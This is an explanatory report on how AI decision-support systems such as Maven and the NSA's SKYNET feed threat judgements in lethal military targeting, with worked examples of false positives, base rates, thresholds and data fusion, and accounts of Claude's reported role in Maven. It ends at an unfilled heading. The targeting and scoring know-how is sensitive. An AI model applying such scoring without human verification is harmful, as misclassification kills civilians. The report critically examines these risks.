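# Threat judgements by people and AI models in lethal targeting, and whether they can be audited

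## What is a threat judgement made by people and models together?

Targeting is how an armed force decides whom or what to attack and by what means. Each decision includes a threat classification, a judgement that a particular person, object or place is a lawful military target. Analysts have long made this judgement from photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Many now also use decision-support systems, software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. An analyst may start with a list ranked by one model, a colleague may check it against material filtered by another, and a commander may approve the result based on a briefing that combines all of this. A wrong classification can result from the data, the model, someone's reading of the output or what one office passed on to the next.

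Military staffs use the word "target" more loosely than lawyers do. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for engagement or other action. NATO's doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), has a wider definition that covers any area, structure, object, person or group, and the United States has reserved the right to keep its own. A staff can therefore list a building as a "target" before anyone has settled whether the law permits an attack on it.

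### One building, from first report to assessment

The example here is an invented one, a two-storey building in a city where an armed group operates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the targeting cycle into six phases, which can overlap and repeat: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases and describes where AI can enter each.

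Before anyone looks at the building, a commander has set priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. Blanchard and Bruun regard using AI to help set goals at this level as more an aspiration than a practice, though wargaming software may influence those goals indirectly.

Then a drone's camera shows cars coming and going at night, and an intercepted call mentions the street. A model can pick out the vehicles in hours of video, search the intercepts and compare the pattern with sites that analysts have already classified as command posts. The analyst has to decide what the activity means. US doctrine separates a target's physical characteristics, such as its shape, location and electronic signature, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how. The Joint Chiefs warn that function is often hard to discern. A camera can record a roof and six cars, but an analyst or a model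 can only infer whether the people inside command fighters or repair engines.

If the analyst thinks the building is worth pursuing, she enters it as a candidate for development and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the building. Once the folder is complete, the target nomination follows, which is the proposal to attack the building. Decision-support systems reportedly already generate and rank lists of proposed targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on, so it can affect the outcome even if every later check works as intended.

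Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate. Under the 2018 US doctrine it is optional. The commander requests it from the intelligence agencies where the risk of mischaracterisation is high or where a place may have both civilian and military uses, and their answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs explain that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. Vetting selectively is a reasonable use of scarce analysts, but it depends on somebody suspecting a problem in advance. A building that seems clear-cut, perhaps because a model gave it a high score, may never go to an outside agency. Software could also help with vetting, for instance by comparing the target folder with newer imagery, while the analysts judge whether a discrepancy matters.

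A validation board, advised by a military lawyer, next checks whether striking the building would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when US forces may fire. The staff also keep a no-strike list of places protected by law or orders, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Software can check coordinates against this list in moments, but the list must be current. The board must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

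Specialists then select a weapon and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property. Trained and certified staff follow a repeatable method for this estimate. Some commentators think models could improve it by mapping critical infrastructure, and Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on doctrine and the law of war, to help choose munitions. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, casualty estimates inform the decision to strike but may not alone determine it, and cases above a set limit go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, raises the concern that over-reliance on computation may displace the qualitative judgement that such a rule is meant to protect.

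Commanders approve targets as a list. Staff merge the nominations into a ranked draft, condense each folder into a short brief and present a plan to the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or amends the list. The commander normally hears a summary of the plan, so a doubt that the first analyst recorded in the folder may be lost when staff condense the folder or when they summarize the plan. Militaries have reportedly begun to use language models for attack planning, which adds another step where such a doubt could be lost.

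Before the strike, the unit carrying it out plans the mission and checks whether the target still serves the commander's objectives and whether its location is accurate. Models can track vehicles at the site or recommend an available aircraft. The people in charge must confirm the identification and order the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, sometimes with software that detects destroyed structures in imagery. The Joint Chiefs list four products of this phase: battle damage assessment, munitions effectiveness assessment, collateral damage assessment and recommendations on whether to strike again. A collateral damage assessment may expose a mistaken classification, but rechecking whether the building was a command post is not the stated purpose of any of the four.

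### Planned targets and targets found on the day

The path just described is deliberate targeting, which works from lists. Some targets have a fixed time of attack, while others are "on call", with a plan ready for when the force locates them. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds, or decides to attack, during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Australian Defence Force called the two categories "planned" and "immediate" until *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) changed the terms to match allied doctrine.

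Suppose there is no folder on the building and a drone crew sees men carry rockets into it. The crew and its headquarters now work through a shorter sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" the target is to confirm its identity and exact position. The "target" step includes validation, the legal check and the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but they accept that staff may characterise a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. They expect a much shorter process of coordination and approval when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons.

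Software is attractive under such time pressure because it can search and compare faster than a person. Blanchard and Bruun see a risk that this speed will let attacks follow one another before better information arrives or before anyone has noticed the civilians. Speed can also reduce scrutiny in deliberate targeting. If a model nominates targets faster than the staff can examine them, each one gets less attention even though none is urgent.

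### Places and people

US doctrine sorts targets into facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual entities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on standards for target development, *CJCSI 3370.01*, has a separate annex for individuals, and the US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) has a separate process for "high-value individuals".

A building stays at its coordinates, and analysts can compare images of it over years, but its use can change. If enemy troops occupy a school, it may become a lawful target, and if they leave, it may cease to be one. A record with an accurate location but an outdated description is therefore dangerous. On 28 February 2026, US forces hit a school in Minab, Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths.

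When the possible target is a person, analysts must establish who he is, what part he plays in the fighting and where he is at the moment of attack. A model may propose him because his movements and contacts statistically resemble those of people already under suspicion, but those suspicions may be mistaken. If the force attacks him at home, it must also judge the house and the people in it, because correctly identifying a fighter does not make his family or neighbours lawful targets.

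### What the law requires of the judgement

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, imposes three duties on an attacker. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions and in customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives. Under the treaty, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Fighters are generally lawful targets, subject to protections such as those for the wounded and those who surrender. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

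States apply the test for objects differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count an object's contribution to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, a term that does not appear in the treaty. Two armed forces could train models on the same photographs of an oil depot but label them differently, each correctly under its own reading of the law.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so although a model can estimate how many people are in a building, that figure alone does not show how many deaths a particular advantage would justify.

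Precautions in attack are practical steps that make it possible to meet the other duties. The people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Accepting a model's output counts as verification only to the extent that the user has grounds to trust it for that kind of target.

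Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status, and Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty attaches no percentage to "doubt", so a score of 80 out of 100 does not by itself determine whether an attacker has complied. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though the US Department of Defense added its own presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023.

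### Advice and autonomy

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. People make general decisions in advance, such as which types of target it may attack, and the weapon applies them to particular objects. Blanchard and Bruun place these weapons only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision-support systems can be used throughout it. Decision-support software can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action. Much of it predates modern AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot tell how the system got from an input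 to its output.

The boundary between advice and autonomy depends partly on how a force configures its equipment. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, detects and selects targets. In manual mode an operator then decides whether to engage them, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages them without that decision. Blanchard and Bruun add that an advisory system can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator merely approves what appears on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes this more likely. Nadibaidze and colleagues also use the word "support" with reservations, because it implies that the software improves human judgement.

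Sources disagree about how much influence models have at the start of the targeting cycle. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that these systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE relays the Israeli military's account that it uses AI only in early intelligence gathering, with corroboration and legal review afterwards. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because nomination comes early and later reviewers examine the targets already nominated. The disagreement is about whether those reviewers seek independent evidence or mostly reread the evidence that produced the nomination.

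Outsiders can rarely settle that for a given strike. According to media reports cited in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Maven Smart System, a US military decision-support platform, was key to the rapid targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Those reports concern the campaign as a whole, and Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in any particular use of force without privileged access.

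### Two kinds of wrong classification

A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that a person or model has wrongly classified as a military target. A false negative is a military target that a person or model has missed or classified as civilian. False positives can lead to civilian deaths, and false negatives can leave in place a threat that later kills soldiers or civilians. A force that accepts weaker evidence will generally get more false positives and fewer false negatives, so when it decides how much evidence to require, it also decides who bears the risk.

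In an autonomous weapon, a false positive leads directly to an attack unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun explain that with decision support, harm follows only if a person accepts the error and acts on it. The human step is a safeguard to the extent that the person can recognise the error and has the time and authority to reject it.

A false positive is an error in classifying the target, so civilian deaths do not on their own prove one. If our building was a command post and the blast killed a family next door, the classification was correct, and the legal questions concern proportionality and precautions. The classification was wrong if the building was a repair shop, even if it stood empty when the bomb fell and nobody died.

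### Explanation, reconstruction and disclosure

Auditability is how well a reviewer who was not involved in a decision can reconstruct and test it afterwards. It depends on an audit trail, which is the stored record of data, model version, outputs, human actions and times. People who ask for "transparency" in military AI often mean one of three things.

Explaining a model's output means showing why the software gave the building a high score, for example because of the night traffic or one intercepted call. Even the developers of many current models can do this only in part. Reconstructing the decision means establishing which images the model processed and when they were taken, what score appeared, who saw it, what else that person consulted and who approved the strike. Disclosing the decision means giving some of this information to the public, the victims' families or a court.

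A force can achieve one without the others. Suppose the log shows that version 4 of a model scored the building at 80 and that an analyst accepted the score after twenty seconds without opening the images. A reviewer could find that check inadequate even if no one can explain the score. Conversely, a force may be able to fully explain a simple rule-based program but have no record of who relied on it. Blanchard and Bruun expect both technical and organisational traceability to be difficult, because many people and several systems may contribute before a commander decides. The electronic target folder is a natural place to keep such a record, but a folder that stores only the final assessment would not show how the analyst reached it.

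Secrecy is poor evidence about what a military has on file. The US services, for example, have written procedures for finding and striking targets at short notice, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but restrict their distribution. Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July 2026 that the Department of Defense had still issued no official statement on Minab. That is a failure of disclosure, but the department may hold either a complete record of the Minab decision or a poor one.

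## How does a model turn surveillance data into a threat score, and how often is it wrong?

A threat score is a number that expresses how closely a person, object or place resembles the military targets in a model's training data. The score measures only this resemblance, so a model can work as designed and still nominate a civilian as a target. A lorry can look like a missile launcher from above, and a journalist may travel and make phone calls much as a courier does.

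Some models detect objects in imagery, and others score people from records of their calls and movements. Data-fusion software combines these results with other intelligence and ranks possible targets, and users can now query it through a language model. The US military's Maven Smart System includes object detection, data fusion and a language model. The most detailed public evidence on how models score people comes from leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) slides about a 2012 experiment named SKYNET.

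### Detecting objects in imagery

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an executive of the commercial satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Google supplied early technology for Maven and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analytics company Palantir replaced Google and remains the main industry partner.

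To train an object detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box "tank", "lorry" or "building". The model then predicts boxes and labels for the same images, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the human boxes and labels. Given a new image, the trained model returns a position, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each region that may contain an object. The software displays the boxes whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. In the Maven Smart System these boxes are yellow, and CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels.

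A confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked, on similar images, that about 80% of the boxes with that score are correct. Engineers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. A detector calibrated on desert images may be badly overconfident over a forest.

Maven's algorithms have performed worse when the terrain or weather changed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms were also less reliable in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the Pentagon kept about two dozen of more than 1,500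 algorithms for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. Emelia Probasco of CSET observed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developing the Maven Smart System in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. She credits the quick response to a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback that brought developers and soldiers together.

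Even a correct label describes only what an object looks like. C4ISRNET reported that in the first Scarlet Dragon test, in 2020, an algorithm helped the teams find an inflatable tank standing in the open at an army base in North Carolina. The inflatable tank was the intended target of the exercise, but in a war, a missile fired because of the same detection would be aimed at a decoy.

Manson reported the most quoted accuracy figures for Maven in Bloomberg in 2024. In tests, the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures don't include a count of false positives, which a targeting staff needs, so nobody can work out from them how many of Maven's labels were wrong. For example, a detector could find six of the ten tanks in an image, or 60%, and also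 label 30 lorries as tanks, so that 30 of its 36 labels were wrong.

The figures also do not form a trend. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, a week into the first combat trials. The later 60% figure does not show that Maven declined, since the tests used different imagery and probably different standards of success. The Afghan figure in Manson's book is not an update either, since it presumably predates the US withdrawal of 2021.

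No later test with published results appears to have replaced the 2024 figures, so they should be treated as historical, and the system's current accuracy is publicly unknown. CSIS writes that the system's performance has "improved dramatically", but its evidence concerns speed, staffing and features rather than accuracy. The Pentagon counted about 20,000 users in 2025, and by September 2026 there were more than 100,000, according to the official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

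### Scoring people from their phone records

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a leaked NSA presentation of 20 slides, dated 5 June 2012. The NSA wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership in Pakistan. It had a handful of known couriers and looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways, without tracing who had called whom. It used metadata, which are records of when and where a phone made or received calls, not of what anyone said.

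The analysts first turned each phone's records into 80 features. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day. They computed these features for about 55 million "selectors" (the agency's word for identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

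Next, the analysts needed examples with known answers. For couriers they had seven pairs of phone and SIM-card numbers. For everyone else they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. If the sample included a few couriers, any that the model flagged would count as false alarms, which would make the model look slightly worse than it was.

Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the other phones when it used all the features and 43% when it used only the outgoing-activity features.

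The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers and, if so, whether it received few calls. Gorilla Radio's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of an Ars Technica article, explains that the method builds the trees from random subsets of the training data and averages their predictions into one score, much as a spam filter scores an email. To test the forest, the analysts held out each courier in turn, trained on the rest and checked the held-out courier's score. The forest flagged 0.18% of the other phones while missing half of the couriers.

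The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data reduced the false alarm rate further, to 0.008%, but the model again missed half of the couriers.

Both rates produce thousands of false positives in a population of 55 million. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* multiplied 0.18% by 55 million and got about 99,000 false positives. At 0.008%, the result is about 4,400. The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers existed. If there had been 100, a model that missed half of them at the lower rate would have flagged 50 couriers and about 4,400 other people, so about 99% of its list would have been wrong.

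Statisticians also objected to the evidence behind the rates. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Jim Treinen, a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, said that such a small training set could make the results overly optimistic. The rates do rest on few cases. With seven couriers, finding or missing one changes the miss rate by about 14 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 0.008% on 100,000 test phones is eight phones.

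The slides describe a procedure that held out each known courier from the training data, which is standard practice. This partly answers another criticism, from an expert quoted by ZME Science, who called the assessment worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training. But the procedure cannot make up for the small number of couriers, or show that the seven the NSA had already identified resembled those it had not.

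The added numbers brought a different problem. Someone mentioned in a report about couriers is not necessarily a courier, and the analysts kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, a behaviour the model would then measure. The forest may therefore have become better at finding frequent travellers. At the same time, one of the analysts' own metrics, the mean reciprocal rank, fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. This metric is higher when held-out couriers appear nearer the top of the list.

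To test the model on the full 55 million, the analysts counted how many of the highest-scoring selectors the agency had already "tasked", or marked for surveillance. Of the top 500, 21 were tasked, compared with fewer than one expected from a random draw. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that selectors the agency already suspected appeared among the top scores much more often than they would by chance, but not whether those suspicions were correct or who the other 479 were.

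On one slide, the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, whom the slide describes as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who meets militants has to travel to remote places and contact people who are hard to reach, so Zaidan's travel and contacts could produce a high score whether or not he is a member.

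The evidence in the Ars Technica article does not fully support its title. The slides describe preliminary research, and no public document connects a SKYNET score to a particular drone strike. Popular Science noted that the NSA might since have refined or dropped the method, and the agency did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about later use. SKYNET is good evidence of how such a model works and how its makers tested it. The same questions apply to later systems that score people, such as Israel's Lavender.

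### Base rates and thresholds

The false alarm rate is the share of civilians whom a model flags. A commander looking at a list of flagged names needs to know what share of the list is wrong. The two shares can be very different, because the second also depends on the base rate, which is the share of true targets in the population the model examines.

In an invented population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 (3%) are members of an armed group and 970,000 are civilians. A model detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, so its list holds 27,000 members and 9,700 civilians. Civilians make up 26% of the 36,700 people listed, even though the model wrongly flagged only 1% of all civilians.

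In a region where 0.3% of the people are members, the same model finds 2,700 of the 3,000 members and flags 9,970 of the 997,000 civilians, so 79% of the people on its list are civilians. The model's error rates are the same as before, but this region has far more civilians for each member.

The general formula for precision, the share of a model's nominations that are correct, is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

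where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of members detected and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged. When *b* is very small, even a small *f* dominates the denominator. A developer who advertises a "99% accurate" model without naming the population has not given a commander enough information to judge the list.

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a person goes on the list. The middle row of the table shows the model just described, and the other two rows show the same model with invented rates for a stricter and a looser threshold. The counts are for the population in which 3% are members.

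| Threshold | Members detected | Civilians flagged | Correct names | Wrong names | Members missed | Share wrong at 3% base rate | Share wrong at 0.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 12,000 | 5% | 36% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 3,000 | 26% | 79% |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 29,100 | 48,500 | 900 | 63% | 94% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 2,100 members and 38,800 civilians to the list. The people with the highest scores are already on it, so each further loosening adds people who resemble members less closely. If staff ask for more targets than the current threshold supplies, the longer list will therefore tend to be less accurate. The added civilians have done nothing new to attract suspicion and are on the list only because an official loosened the threshold.

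Any statistical method for choosing the right threshold needs a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If a commander regards one wrongly nominated civilian as nine times as bad as one missed fighter, it makes sense to nominate a person only when the probability that they are a fighter exceeds 90%. A commander who regards the two errors as equally bad would accept anything above 50%. The law also limits this choice, since it requires commanders to verify targets as far as feasible and to treat people as civilians in cases of doubt.

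A force can also improve its list by changing whom it examines. If other evidence has already narrowed the million people to 20,000, a quarter of them members, the middle threshold gives 4,500 correct names and 150 wrong ones, assuming the model performs as well within this group. That assumption is doubtful because investigators may have noticed these people for travelling and using their phones in unusual ways, and the civilians among them would then be harder to tell apart from members than civilians in general.

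### Combining feeds and ranking targets

Data fusion combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, which reach a headquarters in different formats. Analysts used to move between unconnected systems or compare printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff had spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

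Fusion software first converts each report into a common format with a time and a position. It then determines which reports concern the same thing, for example whether the vehicle in this morning's satellite image is the one a radar tracked last night. If it links them, the user sees one object with a history. A wrong link can transfer suspicion from one vehicle to another, and the resulting record looks better supported than either report alone.

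How much a second source adds depends on how independent it is of the first. In the example with 3% members, the model flags 90% of members and 1% of civilians, so being flagged multiplies a person's odds of membership by 90. Odds of 3 to 97 become 270 to 97, which is a probability of 74%. Suppose a drone then records behaviour that is ten times as common among members as among civilians. If this evidence is independent, the odds rise tenfold and the probability reaches about 97%. If the second item is instead an analyst's report that draws on the same phone records, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 74%, but software that treats the two as independent will display 97%. The more feeds a system combines, the harder it is for a user to notice that several of them come from the same observation.

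Fusing data sources also spreads old mistakes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven as cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, such as military intelligence databases, to generate targets. An outdated entry in such a database, like the one investigators reportedly found behind the Minab school strike, can then affect everything that relies on it.

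Once the data is on one map, Maven supports the steps up to an attack. In Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, a user selects a detected target, compares aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

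Ranking the targets themselves is a separate task, and Maven's formula for it, if there is a single one, is not public. Such rankings commonly combine how likely something is to be a target with how much it would matter if it were, so an uncertain identification can still rank high. Suppose an analyst values a suspected command post at 100 points and a supply truck at 40. If the evidence makes the command post 50% likely and the truck 95% likely, multiplying value by likelihood gives 50 points for the command post and 38 for the truck. The command post ranks higher, even though it is equally likely to be something else. Staff who read rank as certainty would check the truck more closely, although the command post is the less certain identification.

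Maven's best-documented gain is in labour. Probasco found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped the unit as a whole could choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson a matching fivefold figure for her book, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

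These figures measure capacity, and a faster system may be more or less accurate than the one it replaces. If 5% of nominations were wrong, 1,000 a day would include 50 mistakes and 5,000 would include 250, before any review. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because users can validate the AI's labels in the same interface. Manson reports that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check. Both may be right, since CSIS is describing a software feature, but only Manson's account addresses how much checking people do in practice.

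### What Claude did in Maven

A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. In a system such as Maven, other software retrieves relevant records and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model then writes an answer, a summary or a proposed course of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. In documents seen by CSIS, Palantir lists tools for analysing uploaded documents and building interactive assistants.

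Errors in a paragraph written by a language model are harder to count than those of an object detector. A detector's box around a lorry is either right or wrong, but a paragraph may get every fact right and still omit the one report that contradicts its conclusion. It may also connect two events when no source supports the connection. The paragraph comes with no calibrated score, and there is no published error rate for any language model in this role.

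For Maven, that model was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Officials have confirmed little about its use in the war against Iran. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrased Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations there. In a public statement reproduced by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote that AI tools had reduced work from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The statement does not mention Claude. Neither official said which tasks Claude performed.

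The more specific claims come from unnamed people. Two sources familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios among Claude's uses.

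Defense One disputes the implication that Claude chose targets. Relying partly on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says the chatbot makes no targeting recommendations of its own, but helps the operator coordinate Maven's other modules, several of which existed before any language model. This only partly conflicts with the Post's report, because the Post's sources credited the combination of Maven and Claude, and an older module could have produced the list while Claude helped users query it.

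Later testimony is harder to reconcile with the idea that the language model is only an interface. Sources told the BBC that officials fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline). A person who had been shown the system by Palantir said officials often used the technology to compile the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command. If that is accurate, a language model has helped write the summaries commanders work from, whether or not it ever proposed a target.

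Accounts also conflict on when this ended. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in operations against Iran at the end of September or the start of October. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael may have meant that the formal transition was complete while some users kept their access, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out.

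According to Michael, Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they prefer to Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they find faster. He did not compare the models' accuracy. Since the language model can change while the platform keeps its name, an error rate measured for "Maven" one month may not apply the next.

### Why the true error rate is hard to measure

To measure how often a model is wrong, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning cases where the right answer is known independently of the model. This is easy to get for tanks on a training range, because the people running the exercise put them there. For membership of a clandestine group, ground truth usually consists of earlier intelligence judgements. A model trained on those judgements inherits their mistakes, and a test against the same judgements will count those mistakes as correct answers.

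Even when every fact is correct, the error rate depends on how "member" is defined. An armed group may employ fighters, couriers, accountants, police officers and clerks, and many of them may be civilians under the law. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 members in the earlier example hold only civilian posts, and that the model detects them as reliably as it detects fighters. The list of 36,700 names then includes 18,000 fighters, 9,000 civilian employees and 9,700 people with no connection to the group. The share of names listed wrongly is 26% if all members count as correct, but 51% if only fighters do.

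Strikes provide little evidence of whether the targets were correctly identified. Aerial damage assessment can establish that a building has collapsed, but identifying the dead and their roles may require access to the site, witnesses, documents or a surviving phone. The attacking force may have none of these and may have moved on to the next target. If staff record everyone killed as a member of the targeted group unless contrary evidence turns up, the apparent error rate will be lower where nobody investigates. If developers then used those records as new training examples, the model's earlier nominations would be treated as correct, including any mistakes that nobody had found.

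Outcomes also come from a skewed sample, because the force investigates and attacks people above the threshold and learns almost nothing about those below it. The force will learn of some missed members when they attack, and will never learn of others. An estimate of the miss rate based on known members, as SKYNET's was, covers only the kind of member the agency could already find.

A threat score can also become less accurate after testing because people's behaviour changes. In war, civilians flee, share phones, replace SIM cards and travel at odd hours, all of which could alter the features that a model like SKYNET uses. Members of an armed group who suspect that phones give them away will also change their habits, or leave their phones with someone else. A score that was good at separating members from civilians before the war may be bad at it a month later, even if the software is the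 same.

Measuring rare errors also requires large tests. If an evaluator runs a model on a group of confirmed civilians and gets no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group, at the usual 95% confidence level. To confirm a rate as low as SKYNET's 0.008%, the evaluator would need to establish the innocence of about 37,500 people individually. Drawing people at random from the phone network is much easier, but the evaluator then assumes they are innocent instead of checking.

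Estimating how much of a finished list is wrong takes far less work. A force could draw 200 names at random and have analysts investigate each person without seeing the scores, using sources that the model did not use. If 26% turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The analysts would have to agree on who counts as a member and have a category for cases they could not resolve. The result would apply only to that list, threshold and month, so the force would have to repeat the exercise whenever the population, the data or the model changed.

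## How many of a model's errors does a human reviewer catch?

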